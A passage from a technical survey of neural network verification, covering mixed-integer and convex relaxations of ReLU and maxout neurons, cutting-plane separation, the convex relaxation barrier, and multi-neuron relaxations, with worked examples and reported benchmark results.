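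$$\max\{p_i z,\; w_i x_i - q_i(1-z)\} \;\le\; s_i \;\le\; \min\{q_i z,\; w_i x_i - p_i(1-z)\}.$$

The limits on each contribution do not depend on the other contributions, so suitable copies exist exactly when $y \ge 0$, $y \ge w \cdot x + b$, and $y - bz$ lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits.

The upper limits give the new inequalities. Each is the smaller of two expressions, so $y$ must satisfy the inequality we get from every possible choice between them. If $I$ is the set of inputs for which we choose the second expression, the inequality is

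$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} \bigl(w_i x_i - p_i(1-z)\bigr) + \Bigl(b + \sum_{i \notin I} q_i\Bigr) z.$$

Each subset $I$ of the inputs with non-zero weights gives one such inequality. These inequalities, together with $y \ge w \cdot x + b$, $y \ge 0$ and the limits on $x$ and $z$, form the ideal formulation.

The lower limits turn out to be redundant. Choosing the second expression for the inputs in a set $J$ gives

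$$y \ge \sum_{i \in J}(w_i x_i - q_i) + hz,\qquad h = b + \sum_{i \in J} q_i + \sum_{i \notin J} p_i.$$

If $h \le 0$, the right-hand side is never positive, so $y \ge 0$ implies the inequality. If $h > 0$, the right-hand side is largest at $z = 1$, where it is at most $w \cdot x + b$, so the constraint $y \ge w \cdot x + b$ implies the inequality.

Anderson and colleagues do the same calculation by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by combining each of its lower limits with each of its upper limits. The result is ideal because every corner of a projected polyhedron comes from a corner of the original, where $z$ is an integer.

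The inequalities are also easy to check directly. If $z = 1$, the right-hand side is the pre-activation with every input outside $I$ replaced by its most favourable value, so it is at least the true output. If $z = 0$, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of non-negative terms.

For the two-input example, there are four inequalities:

| Subset I | Inequality | Right-hand side at x = (1, 0), z = 0.5 |
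|---|---|---|
| neither input | y ≤ 0.5z | 0.25 |
| both inputs | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z | 0.25 |
| input 1 | y ≤ x₁ − 0.5z | 0.75 |
| input 2 | y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z | −0.25 |

The first two inequalities are the upper bounds of the big-M model, as they are for every neuron, and the other two are new. Adding $y \le x_2 - 0.5z$ to $y \le 0.5z$ eliminates $z$ and leaves $y \le 0.5x_2$, one of the two upper faces of the convex hull. The inequality for input 1 gives the other face in the same way.

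When the neuron is unstable, each inequality is facet-defining, so none is redundant. The formulation has $n + 2$ variables, so a proof needs $n + 2$ affinely independent feasible points that satisfy the inequality with equality. Two of them are the corner with the lowest pre-activation, where $y = z = 0$, and the corner with the highest, where $y = u$ and $z = 1$. We get the other $n$ points by changing one input at a time slightly, starting from the lowest corner if the input is outside $I$ and from the highest if it is in $I$.

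An exact description in these variables therefore needs exponentially many inequalities. A neuron that takes a 4-by-4 patch of pixels as input has 65,536 of them, and one that takes a whole 784-pixel image of a digit has about $10^{236}$.

### Finding the violated inequality

A solver can work with such a large family because it can find the most violated member in one pass over the inputs. Given the values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ in the current LP solution, it has to choose the subset $I$ that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Each input contributes either $w_i x_i - p_i(1-z)$ or $q_i z$, and its choice does not affect the others. The solver therefore puts input $i$ in $I$ when

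$$w_i x_i < p_i(1-z) + q_i z.$$

If $y$ exceeds the resulting right-hand side, the solver adds that inequality. Otherwise, the point satisfies every inequality in the family. Checking every neuron in a network takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the network once.

At the point $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 0.25$, $z = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for both inputs. The first input is above it and the second below it, so $I$ contains only input 2. The inequality $y \le x_2 - 0.5z$ has a right-hand side of −0.25, so the point violates it by 0.5.

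To see the effect of the cut, suppose we maximise $y - 0.3x_2$ over this neuron. The big-M relaxation has its optimum at the point above, with value 0.25. After we add the cut, the linear program returns $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 0.5$ and $z = 1$, with value 0.2. This point is feasible for the neuron and therefore optimal, so one of the two missing inequalities is enough to solve the problem without branching.

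Anderson and colleagues recommend starting from the big-M model and adding the new inequalities in this way. The small starting model keeps the linear programs quick to solve, and the binary variables remain available for branching and for the solver's own cuts.

### Maxima of several functions

A ReLU is the larger of two linear functions, one of which is zero. Max pooling compares more than two, and so do maxout neurons, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Consider

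$$y = \max_{k=1,\dots,d} f^k(x),\qquad f^k(x) = w^k \cdot x + b^k,$$

with a binary variable $z_k$ for each function, exactly one of which equals 1.

Even the big-M model for this maximum can be tightened. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the two candidates are $f^1 = 10x_1 + x_2$ and $f^2 = 10x_1 + x_3$. Tjeng and colleagues compute the constant from separate bounds on each candidate. Since $f^2$ is at most 11 and $f^1$ is at least 0, their model requires $y \le f^1 + 11z_2$. Anderson and colleagues bound the difference $f^2 - f^1$ at the same input. The shared term $10x_1$ cancels, leaving $x_3 - x_2$, which is at most 1, so their constraint is $y \le f^1 + z_2$.

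We can tighten the constants further by considering only inputs where the selected function is the largest. This takes one linear program for each ordered pair of functions, or 12 for a 2-by-2 pooling window and 72 for a 3-by-3 one. If a program is infeasible, its selected function is never the largest and we can drop it.

To get the full strength of Balas's formulation, we again give each function its own copy $x^k$ of the inputs. For fixed $x$ and $z$, the upper limit on $y$ is then the optimum of

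$$\max\ \sum_{k=1}^d \bigl(w^k \cdot x^k + b^k z_k\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x = \sum_{k=1}^d x^k,\qquad \underline{x} z_k \le x^k \le \overline{x} z_k.$$

No constraint links one input to another, so the problem splits into a separate one for each input. We start each copy at its lower limit and distribute the remaining $x_i - \underline{x}_i$ among the functions. Function $k$ can receive at most $(\overline{x}_i - \underline{x}_i)z_k$, and each unit it receives adds $w_i^k$ to the objective. This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited capacity is filled with divisible goods. The optimal solution fills the functions with the largest $w_i^k$ first.

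Suppose an input between 0 and 1 has weights 3, 2 and 1 in three functions, and the LP solution has $x = 0.6$ and $z = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The first function receives 0.5 of $x$, its maximum, the second receives the remaining 0.1, and the third receives nothing. The input contributes $3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.1 = 1.7$. Linear programming duality turns this solution into a linear upper bound on the contribution, determined by the function that receives the last of $x$. Here that is the second function, so the bound is $2x + z_1$, which also equals 1.7.

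For an input $i$ whose supply runs out at function $t$, the limit is

$$w_i^t x_i + \sum_{k=1}^d \max\bigl\{(w_i^k - w_i^t)\underline{x}_i,\; (w_i^k - w_i^t)\overline{x}_i\bigr\}\, z_k.$$

Summing these limits over all inputs and adding $\sum_k b^k z_k$ gives the most violated inequality. Each way of assigning one of the $d$ functions to each of the $n$ inputs gives one inequality, so there are $d^n$ in total. After sorting the weights, the solver can find the most violated one in time proportional to $nd$.

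With two functions, the formulation is ideal, and setting one of them to zero gives the ReLU inequalities. With three or more, it is only hereditarily sharp, meaning that it stays sharp when the solver fixes some of the binary variables. Its relaxation may still have corners where binary variables take fractional values, but each subproblem in the search tree starts from the best possible relaxation of the maximum given the remaining choices.

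### Categorical inputs

Some networks take categories as input instead of pixel values. For example, the input to a network that predicts whether a protein will bind to a piece of DNA is a sequence of bases, each one of four types. The usual one-hot encoding represents each base by four numbers, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. Treating these numbers as independent inputs between 0 and 1 ignores the fact that they add up to 1.

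A neuron that takes a single categorical feature has at most one possible output per category. Its output is then a linear function of the one-hot inputs, so the neuron needs no binary variable. The difficulty comes from combining several features in one neuron.

In the distribution problem, each feature now has several kinds of supply. Category $j$ supplies $x_j$, function $k$ must receive a total of $z_k$, and the profit per unit depends on both the category and the function. This is a transportation problem, the task of shipping goods from several warehouses to several customers as profitably as possible. An ordinary input between two limits is the special case with two categories, one for each end of its range, which is why a knapsack was enough before.

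For a ReLU, the problem is easy with any number of categories because there are only two functions. The active piece gets $z$ units in total, drawn from the categories with the highest weights first. Suppose the four bases at one position have weights 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the LP solution has $x = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ and $z = 0.5$. The best selection uses all of the bases with weights 3 and 2, so the position contributes at most $0.25 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.25$. The box inequalities would allow 1.5, because they let every base contribute its full amount even though the total would exceed $z$.

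Anderson and colleagues show that the resulting ReLU formulation is ideal. Its separation routine takes time proportional to the total number of categories if the weights are already sorted.

### Other activations and neighbouring layers

A leaky ReLU computes $\max(\alpha v, v)$, with a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It scales negative values down instead of setting them to zero, which can help when training stalls because the gradients vanish. As the larger of two linear functions, it has an ideal formulation of the same kind. The formulation also follows directly from the identity

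$$\max(\alpha v, v) = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v),$$

since adding a linear term to the output and rescaling it does not affect whether a formulation is ideal.

A clipped ReLU caps the output at a constant $C$, so it has three pieces and is not a maximum of linear functions. For this activation, Anderson and colleagues give a big-M model with three binary variables and two exponentially large families of cuts, one bounding the output from above and the other from below. They determine which cuts are facet-defining and separate both families in linear time, but they do not claim that the model is ideal. The cap also helps verification by limiting how far the bounds can grow from layer to layer.

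Ideal formulations of individual neurons do not combine into an ideal formulation of the network, so an early version of the paper also contains inequalities that link a neuron to the binary variables of the previous layer. Suppose an input $x_k$ is the output of a ReLU with upper limit $\overline{x}_k$ and binary variable $z'_k$. If that ReLU is inactive, $x_k$ is zero, so for a positive weight the limit $w_k \overline{x}_k z$ on its contribution can become $w_k \overline{x}_k z'_k$. But the big-M model of the previous layer already contains $x_k \le \overline{x}_k z'_k$, so the single-neuron inequality that uses $w_k x_k$ is at least as strong. A similar argument covers negative weights. The linking inequalities can therefore help only if the previous layer's constants are looser than the limits they use.

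### Tests on two small networks

Anderson and colleagues tested the practical value of the new inequalities on a digit classifier that they trained twice, once in the standard way and once with L1 regularisation, the penalty on absolute weights that Xiao and colleagues had used. The network has a convolutional layer with 676 ReLUs, a second convolution without ReLUs, and a layer of 16 ReLUs before the ten outputs. It classified 97.2% of the test images correctly after standard training and 98.0% with L1.

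For each version, they drew 100 random images and paired each with a random wrong class. Each problem was to find the exact maximum margin for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and stable neurons had no binary variables. Gurobi ran on a single thread with a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem.

They compared four methods. The first adds the new inequalities to the big-M model and turns off Gurobi's own cuts. The other three are the big-M model with Gurobi's default cuts, the big-M model without any cuts, and the extended formulation with Gurobi's default settings. Times are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme cases. The gap is the relative difference between the solver's two bounds when it stopped:

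| Method | Time, standard | Gap, standard | Fastest on | Time, L1 | Gap, L1 | Fastest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, new cuts only | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 | 9 s | 0% | 100 |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 | 435 s | 1.80% | 0 |
| Big-M, no cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 | 1,646 s | 21.52% | 0 |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 | 1,120 s | 3.00% | 0 |

Without any cuts, the solver ran out of time on all 100 problems from the standard network. With Gurobi's general-purpose cuts, it solved 21 and left a far smaller gap on the rest. The new inequalities were about seven times as fast on average as Gurobi's cuts, even though each describes only one neuron and they were used without the solver's other cuts. None of the four methods uses both kinds of cuts on the big-M model, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would work better together.

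The extended formulation is as strong as the new inequalities for a single neuron, but it took five times as long on the standard network. It still solved 81 problems, compared with 21 for the big-M model with Gurobi's cuts, which suggests that at this size a stronger relaxation can make up for a much larger model. The numbers of problems on which each method was fastest add up to 87, so none of the four methods solved the other 13.

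L1 regularisation made the problems easier mainly by making more ReLUs stable. Only 4% of the weights became exactly zero, up from 0.3%, but the share of stable ReLUs rose from 27.8% to 73.1%. This reduced the average number of binary variables from 500 to about 190. With the new inequalities, Gurobi solved all 100 problems within two minutes, and 69 of them in under ten seconds. The big-M model with Gurobi's cuts solved 70 within the time limit. The extended formulation was slightly slower on average than without regularisation.

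These tests isolate the effect of the formulation well, since every method used the same images, network and solver, but they are weaker evidence of how the methods compare on larger verification problems. The networks have 692 ReLUs, while Tjeng and colleagues had already verified one with more than 100,000, helped by its small share of unstable neurons. Each first-layer neuron reads only 16 pixels, and there are only two layers of ReLUs, so there is little of the looseness that accumulates in deep networks. The solver also had to find the exact maximum margin, while a verifier can stop once the sign is determined, so a method that closes the last percent of the gap quickly has an advantage here that it may not have in verification.

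### The bound on a larger network

Anderson and colleagues also tested a wider classifier with convolutional layers of 2,704 and 800 ReLUs, followed by a layer of 100 ReLUs. They allowed perturbations of up to 10/256 per pixel. Because these problems were too hard to solve to optimality, they compared only the dual bounds that each method reached before branching. The averages over 100 problems were as follows:

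| Method | Dual bound | Time | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 302.03 | 3.08 s | – |
| Big-M, new cuts only | 254.95 | 8.13 s | 15.44% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts | 246.87 | 612.65 s | 18.08% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts, 15-second limit | 290.21 | 15 s | 3.75% |
| Extended formulation | none | 1,800 s | – |

The extended formulation had too many copied variables for Gurobi to solve the first linear program within half an hour on any of the problems. If every neuron is unstable, the formulation adds about 328,000 copies to fewer than 4,400 original continuous variables, even though each convolutional neuron takes input from only part of the previous layer.

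The new inequalities gave most of the improvement that Gurobi's cuts did, in about one seventy-fifth of the time. When Gurobi had only 15 seconds, its cuts improved the bound by less than 4%, so general-purpose routines do not find equally useful inequalities quickly. Gurobi's cuts may have reached a slightly better final bound because they can combine constraints from several neurons, which the new inequalities cannot. Another possible reason is that Gurobi called the new separation routine only a few times and stopped while violated inequalities remained, so the new family can achieve more than 15.44%.

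A certificate requires a bound below zero, but the best average bound in the table, 246.87, is still far above that. Even with the strongest of these relaxations, verification therefore depended almost entirely on branching.

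## Relaxations without binary variables, 2019 to 2022

A verifier needs binary variables only if it branches on them. To compute a bound, it can eliminate them from the big-M model and solve a smaller linear program, or use a method that doesn't require an LP solver. These bounds alone certify many images, and a complete verifier can also use them at every node of its search tree.

### The triangle

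Take an unstable neuron with output $y$ and a pre-activation $v$ between $l$ and $u$. Two of its big-M inequalities contain the binary variable, $y \le uz$ and $y \le v - l(1-z)$. Solving each for $z$ gives

$$\frac{y}{u} \;\le\; z \;\le\; 1 - \frac{y - v}{-l}.$$

A suitable fractional $z$ exists exactly when the left-hand side is at most the right-hand side, which simplifies to

$$y \le \frac{u\,(v - l)}{u - l}.$$

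Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$, this inequality describes a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Ruediger Ehlers proposed this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). There he added a linear approximation of the whole network to the encodings he gave to integer programming and logic-based solvers.

The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, so no convex relaxation that uses only $v$ and $y$ can be tighter. It is exactly as tight as the LP relaxation of the big-M model with the same limits, so eliminating $z$ does not loosen the bound.

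### One backward pass

Bound propagation simplifies the triangle further by keeping only one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per neuron. The upper bound is the triangle's slanted side. The lower bound can be $y \ge \alpha v$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower bound parallel to the upper bound. CROWN and DeepPoly use whichever of $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ encloses the smaller area, so $\alpha = 0$ when $-l \ge u$.

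A small network adapted from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) shows the calculation. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 + x_2),\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 0.5 - x_1),$$

$$h_3 = \max(0,\, 0.5 - 1.5h_1 + h_2),\qquad f = 1 + h_2 + h_3.$$

Interval arithmetic puts the three pre-activations in $[-1, 3]$, $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $[-4, 2]$, and gives $f \le 4.5$. With these limits, the CROWN and DeepPoly rule yields the following bounds:

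| Neuron | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.75(2 − x₁ + x₂) |
| h₂ | 0.5 − x₁ | 0.75(1 − x₁) |
| h₃ | 0 | 1.5 − 0.5h₁ + h₂/3 |

The backward pass starts from the output and substitutes one layer at a time. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper bound and one with a negative coefficient its lower bound. Replacing $h_3$ gives

$$f \le 2.5 - 0.5h_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}h_2.$$

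Now $h_1$ has a negative coefficient and $h_2$ a positive one, so

$$f \le 2.5 - 0.5(1 - x_1 + x_2) + (1 - x_1) = 3 - 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

This holds for every input in the box. The right-hand side is largest at $(-1, -1)$, where it equals 4. The true maximum of $f$ is 3, at the same input.

In a real network, backward passes also supply the bounds on each pre-activation, one layer at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the total work therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

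### A quick solution of the dual

Each substitution in the backward pass adds a multiple of one constraint to the objective. In the example, the multipliers are 1 for the upper bound on $h_3$, 4/3 for the upper bound on $h_2$ and 1/2 for the lower bound on $h_1$. If non-negative multipliers combine the constraints of a linear program into a bound on its objective, they form a feasible solution of its dual. The backward pass therefore picks one dual solution of the triangle LP by a fixed rule, usually not the best one. The slope $\alpha$ divides a multiplier between the triangle's two lower sides, with a share $\alpha$ for $y \ge v$ and the rest for $y \ge 0$.

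Salman and colleagues use this connection to relate methods that others had derived separately. The same backward formula gives Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's dual method, and with particular slopes it becomes Fast-Lin or CROWN.

Bound propagation can therefore match the triangle LP but never beat it when both use the same limits. In the example, the two match. Setting each neuron equal to the bound used for it at $(-1, -1)$ gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 1.5$ and $h_3 = 1.5$. This point satisfies every triangle inequality, including those the propagation did not use, so the LP also has value 4. Part of the remaining error comes from the interval limits. Linear programs would narrow the limits on the pre-activation of $h_3$ from $[-4, 2]$ to $[-2.5, 1.25]$, and the triangle LP with these limits gives 3.5.

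### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many relaxations without binary variables, some derived from linear bounds on the activations and others from duality. Salman and colleagues showed that the triangle LP, with pre-activation bounds also computed by triangle LPs, is at least as tight as any method that relaxes each activation over the range of its own pre-activation. They also proved that, for ReLU networks, the dual of the exact, nonconvex problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the relaxed one, so it gives no tighter bound. They called this common limit on tightness the convex relaxation barrier.

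The theorem does not establish how close existing methods come to the limit. If they fell far short, better algorithms for the same relaxation could still make large gains. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the limit directly by solving linear programs, first for the bounds on every neuron and then for the margins. For a network with 10,000 neurons, ten images require about 100,000 linear programs, or roughly 11 days on one machine at ten seconds per program. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

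They first bounded the adversarial error of digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The attack gives lower limits, the two relaxations give upper ones, and Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, with up to an hour per solve, gives a range:

| Training | ε | Gradient attack | Integer programs | Triangle LPs | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
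| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LP-based | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| LP-based | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the third row, the true error is at most 5.78%, but the best possible triangle bound is 10.04%. At least 4.26% of the test images are therefore robust, but no method of this class can prove it. Solving the LPs exactly improves on the much faster dual method by less than this. The gap is small for the networks with LP-based training because their training minimises a bound from the same relaxation.

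A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify on ten images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For MNIST classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest one the triangle LPs certified. On an adversarially trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, the mean certified ε was 0.021 with the dual method and 0.029 with the LPs, while the attack found counterexamples at 0.129. The attack can miss closer counterexamples, which may explain part of this gap.

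The barrier limits how well a given network can be verified. Salman and colleagues point out that training can still produce networks for which loose bounds suffice, and cite work that reached state-of-the-art verified accuracy with plain interval bounds. They also list several ways past the barrier, including relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together, which Anderson and colleagues had done in their ideal formulation with a binary variable.

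### Relaxing the neuron over all its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, including several members of the Anderson team, took this approach without the binary variable. The triangle relaxation, like the big-M relaxation, depends on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum, so it is looser than the convex hull over all the inputs.

The lower side of the hull is $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$. To describe the upper side, we rescale each input $i$ to a variable $t_i$ that is 0 at the end of the input's range where the pre-activation is lowest and 1 at the end where it is highest. Let $c_i$ be the increase in pre-activation as $t_i$ goes from 0 to 1, and let $l$ and $u$ now be the interval limits. Then $v = l + \sum_i c_i t_i$ with every $c_i \ge 0$.

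Because the ReLU is convex, the largest output the hull allows at a point is an average of outputs at corners of the box. Each corner can be described by the set of inputs that are at their upper bounds. Adding an input to a set raises the output by at least as much as adding it to a subset, since the ReLU may still be zero for the subset. The negative of the output is therefore submodular, and the sorting rule for submodular envelopes gives the upper side of the hull.

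Take three inputs between 0 and 1 with the pre-activation $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$, at the point $(0.9, 0.6, 0.2)$. Sorting by decreasing value, we switch on input 1, then 2, then 3:

| Inputs switched on | Pre-activation | Output | Increase | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

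The resulting inequality is $y \le 0.5x_2 + x_3$. At this point it limits $y$ to 0.5, whereas the triangle relaxation allows 0.85. The true output is 0.2.

Every inequality in the family has the same pattern. Inputs added before the pre-activation reaches zero contribute nothing. The input $h$ that takes it to zero or above contributes only the part above zero, and every input in the remaining set $I$ contributes its full increase:

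$$y \;\le\; \Bigl(u - \sum_{i \in I} c_i\Bigr)\, t_h + \sum_{i \in I} c_i t_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad 0 \le u - \sum_{i \in I} c_i < c_h.$$

Many orders give the same inequality, so there are far fewer inequalities than orders, but their number is still exponential in the worst case. A neuron with 16 inputs can have up to 102,960 inequalities, compared with 65,536 in the formulation that keeps the binary variable. Both formulations describe the same hull, but eliminating a variable can increase the number of inequalities needed.

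The same rule solves the separation problem, since sorting the current values of $t_i$ identifies the tightest inequality. A faster selection method finds it in time proportional to the number of inputs. With the ellipsoid method, one can therefore optimise over the stronger relaxation of a whole network in polynomial time.

### Two algorithms and their results

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on the new inequalities. One of them, OptC2V, starts with the triangle LP. In each of three rounds, it solves the LP and adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron. It repeats this procedure for every bound it needs. Because the verifier has to solve so many of these problems, they found this method lighter and more effective than a mixed-integer program with analogous cuts.

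FastC2V uses bound propagation. After the usual backward pass, a forward pass reconstructs the values of all neurons at the relaxed optimum. The algorithm then looks for a violated inequality at each neuron, uses any it finds as that neuron's upper bound, and repeats the backward pass.

In the network with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the forward pass gives the values found above, $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 1.5$ and $h_3 = 1.5$. Two inequalities are available for $h_3$:

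$$h_3 \le 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}h_1,\qquad h_3 \le 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{6}h_1 + h_2.$$

The first has a right-hand side of 4/3, so the point violates it. Using it as the upper bound in a second backward pass gives

$$f \le \tfrac{37}{12} - \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x_2 \le \tfrac{23}{6} \approx 3.83.$$

This improves on the value of 4 that the triangle LP gives with the same limits, although tighter limits alone had lowered that LP's value to 3.5. Stronger inequalities do not replace bound tightening, and OptC2V benefits from both because it keeps the triangle constraints. FastC2V can hold only one upper bound per neuron, and the new bound may be looser elsewhere in the box. The second pass can therefore give a worse result, in which case the algorithm keeps the earlier result. Further rounds did not improve the results in the experiments.

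Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven networks from ERAN, a public collection, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 in each test set. The names of the fully connected networks give the number of layers and their width. Each cell shows the number of images proved robust, with the average time per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | No attack succeeded |
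|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (50.5 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| 9×100 | 182 (1.4 s) | 269 (19.3 s) | 223 (386 s) | 384 (759 s) | 820 |
| 6×200 | 292 (2.4 s) | 477 (25.2 s) | 344 (218 s) | 601 (403 s) | 901 |
| 9×200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57.2 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23.1 s) | 436 (55.4 s) | 746 |
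| ConvBig, MNIST | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15.3 s) | 373 (38.1 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

The triangle LP represents the barrier in this comparison and also supplies the limits. FastC2V proves more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks and takes less time, so using one well-chosen inequality per neuron is often more effective than solving the weaker relaxation exactly. OptC2V proves the most images on every network, but takes 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle LP. On the 6×100 network, it proves more than twice as many images as the triangle LP.

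The last column counts images for which a gradient attack found no counterexample, so it is an upper bound on the number of robust images. On the 9×200 network, this bound is 383 images higher than OptC2V's result. For the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable, so both LP methods treated weights below $10^{-5}$ as zero and verified slightly altered networks.

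### Dual solvers for the stronger relaxation

General-purpose LP solvers account for most of the time in the table's slower columns. Specialised dual solvers avoided them for the triangle relaxation but did not extend easily to the new inequalities, because there are exponentially many inequalities and each adds a dual variable. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with two solvers that keep most of these variables at zero.

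One of these solvers, Active Set, works with the dual variables of a small set of inequalities, which it extends as it runs. It improves the variables by a subgradient method, taking repeated steps in a direction that tightens the bound. Leaving out the other inequalities can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid. How tight it can get depends on how many inequalities fit in memory. De Palma and colleagues report that complete verifiers perform much better with their solvers than with earlier dual algorithms or with LP solvers applied to Anderson and colleagues' formulation.

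### What no single neuron can show

Even a perfect relaxation of every neuron leaves gaps in the relaxation of a network. Let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$y_1 = \max(0, x),\qquad y_2 = \max(0, -x).$$

The difference $y_1 - y_2$ always equals $x$, so the true maximum of $y_1 - y_2 - x$ is 0. But the two triangles allow $y_1 = 0.5$ and $y_2 = 0$ at $x = 0$, which gives 0.5. Each neuron has only one input, so its triangle is already the convex hull, and the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do not tighten it. Bringing back the binary variables but allowing them to be fractional does not tighten the relaxation either, even though the big-M model of each neuron is ideal.

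The missing constraint, $y_1 - y_2 = x$, involves both outputs. The convex hull of the two neurons together is the set of points that satisfy this constraint, $y_1 \ge 0$, $y_2 \ge 0$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. Maximising over this hull gives the correct value of 0.

### Relaxing neurons in groups

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues generalized this idea in 2019. A group of $k$ neurons in the same layer has up to $2^k$ activation patterns, and each pattern makes the group's outputs linear in their pre-activations. The group's possible values therefore form a union of up to $2^k$ polytopes, which the method relaxes to its convex hull.

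The gain depends on which constraints the verifier has on the pre-activations. A result of Salman and colleagues implies that if each pre-activation is only bounded separately, the hull of the group is just the combination of the individual triangles. The method therefore adds constraints that relate the pre-activations to one another. In the example, this constraint is $v_1 + v_2 = 0$. Both neurons can then be active at once only at $v_1 = v_2 = 0$, and the hull of the remaining cases satisfies $y_1 - y_2 = x$.

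Relaxing a whole layer jointly would be tightest, but the computation needed to find the hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes a compromise that divides the layer into disjoint groups of size $k$ and relaxes each one separately, which loses any relation between neurons in different groups.

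Singh and colleagues' verifier, kPoly, can be set against the single-neuron methods because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the same networks and perturbation sizes:

| Network | Triangle LP | kPoly | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 201 | 441 | 429 |
| 9×100 | 223 | 369 | 384 |
| 6×200 | 344 | 574 | 601 |
| 9×200 | 307 | 506 | 528 |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 242 | 347 | 436 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 743 | 736 | 771 |
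| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10 | 373 | 399 | 398 |

kPoly proved more images than the triangle LP on six networks, and OptC2V proved more than kPoly on five. Singh and colleagues reported average times from 40 seconds to eight minutes per image, though on different hardware. The similar totals do not mean that the two methods capture the same information. OptC2V uses the relation between a neuron and its inputs, while kPoly uses relations among neurons in a layer, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them.

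Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, reduced the computation needed for the convex hulls by approximating them with methods from computational geometry. Their verifier also handles activations that are not piecewise linear. Compared with earlier work, it proved robustness for up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a realistic autonomous driving network within a few minutes.

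### Limits of multi-neuron relaxations

Larger groups give tighter bounds, which raises the question of whether a large enough group would make the relaxation exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it would not, even if the method computed the exact convex hull of every layer. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with the outputs

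$$y_1 = \max(0,\, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5),\qquad y_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

The rest of the network computes $|y_1 - 1| + |y_2 - 1|$, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. If either output is zero, its term alone equals 1. If both are positive, they sum to $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1, so the two terms add up to at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

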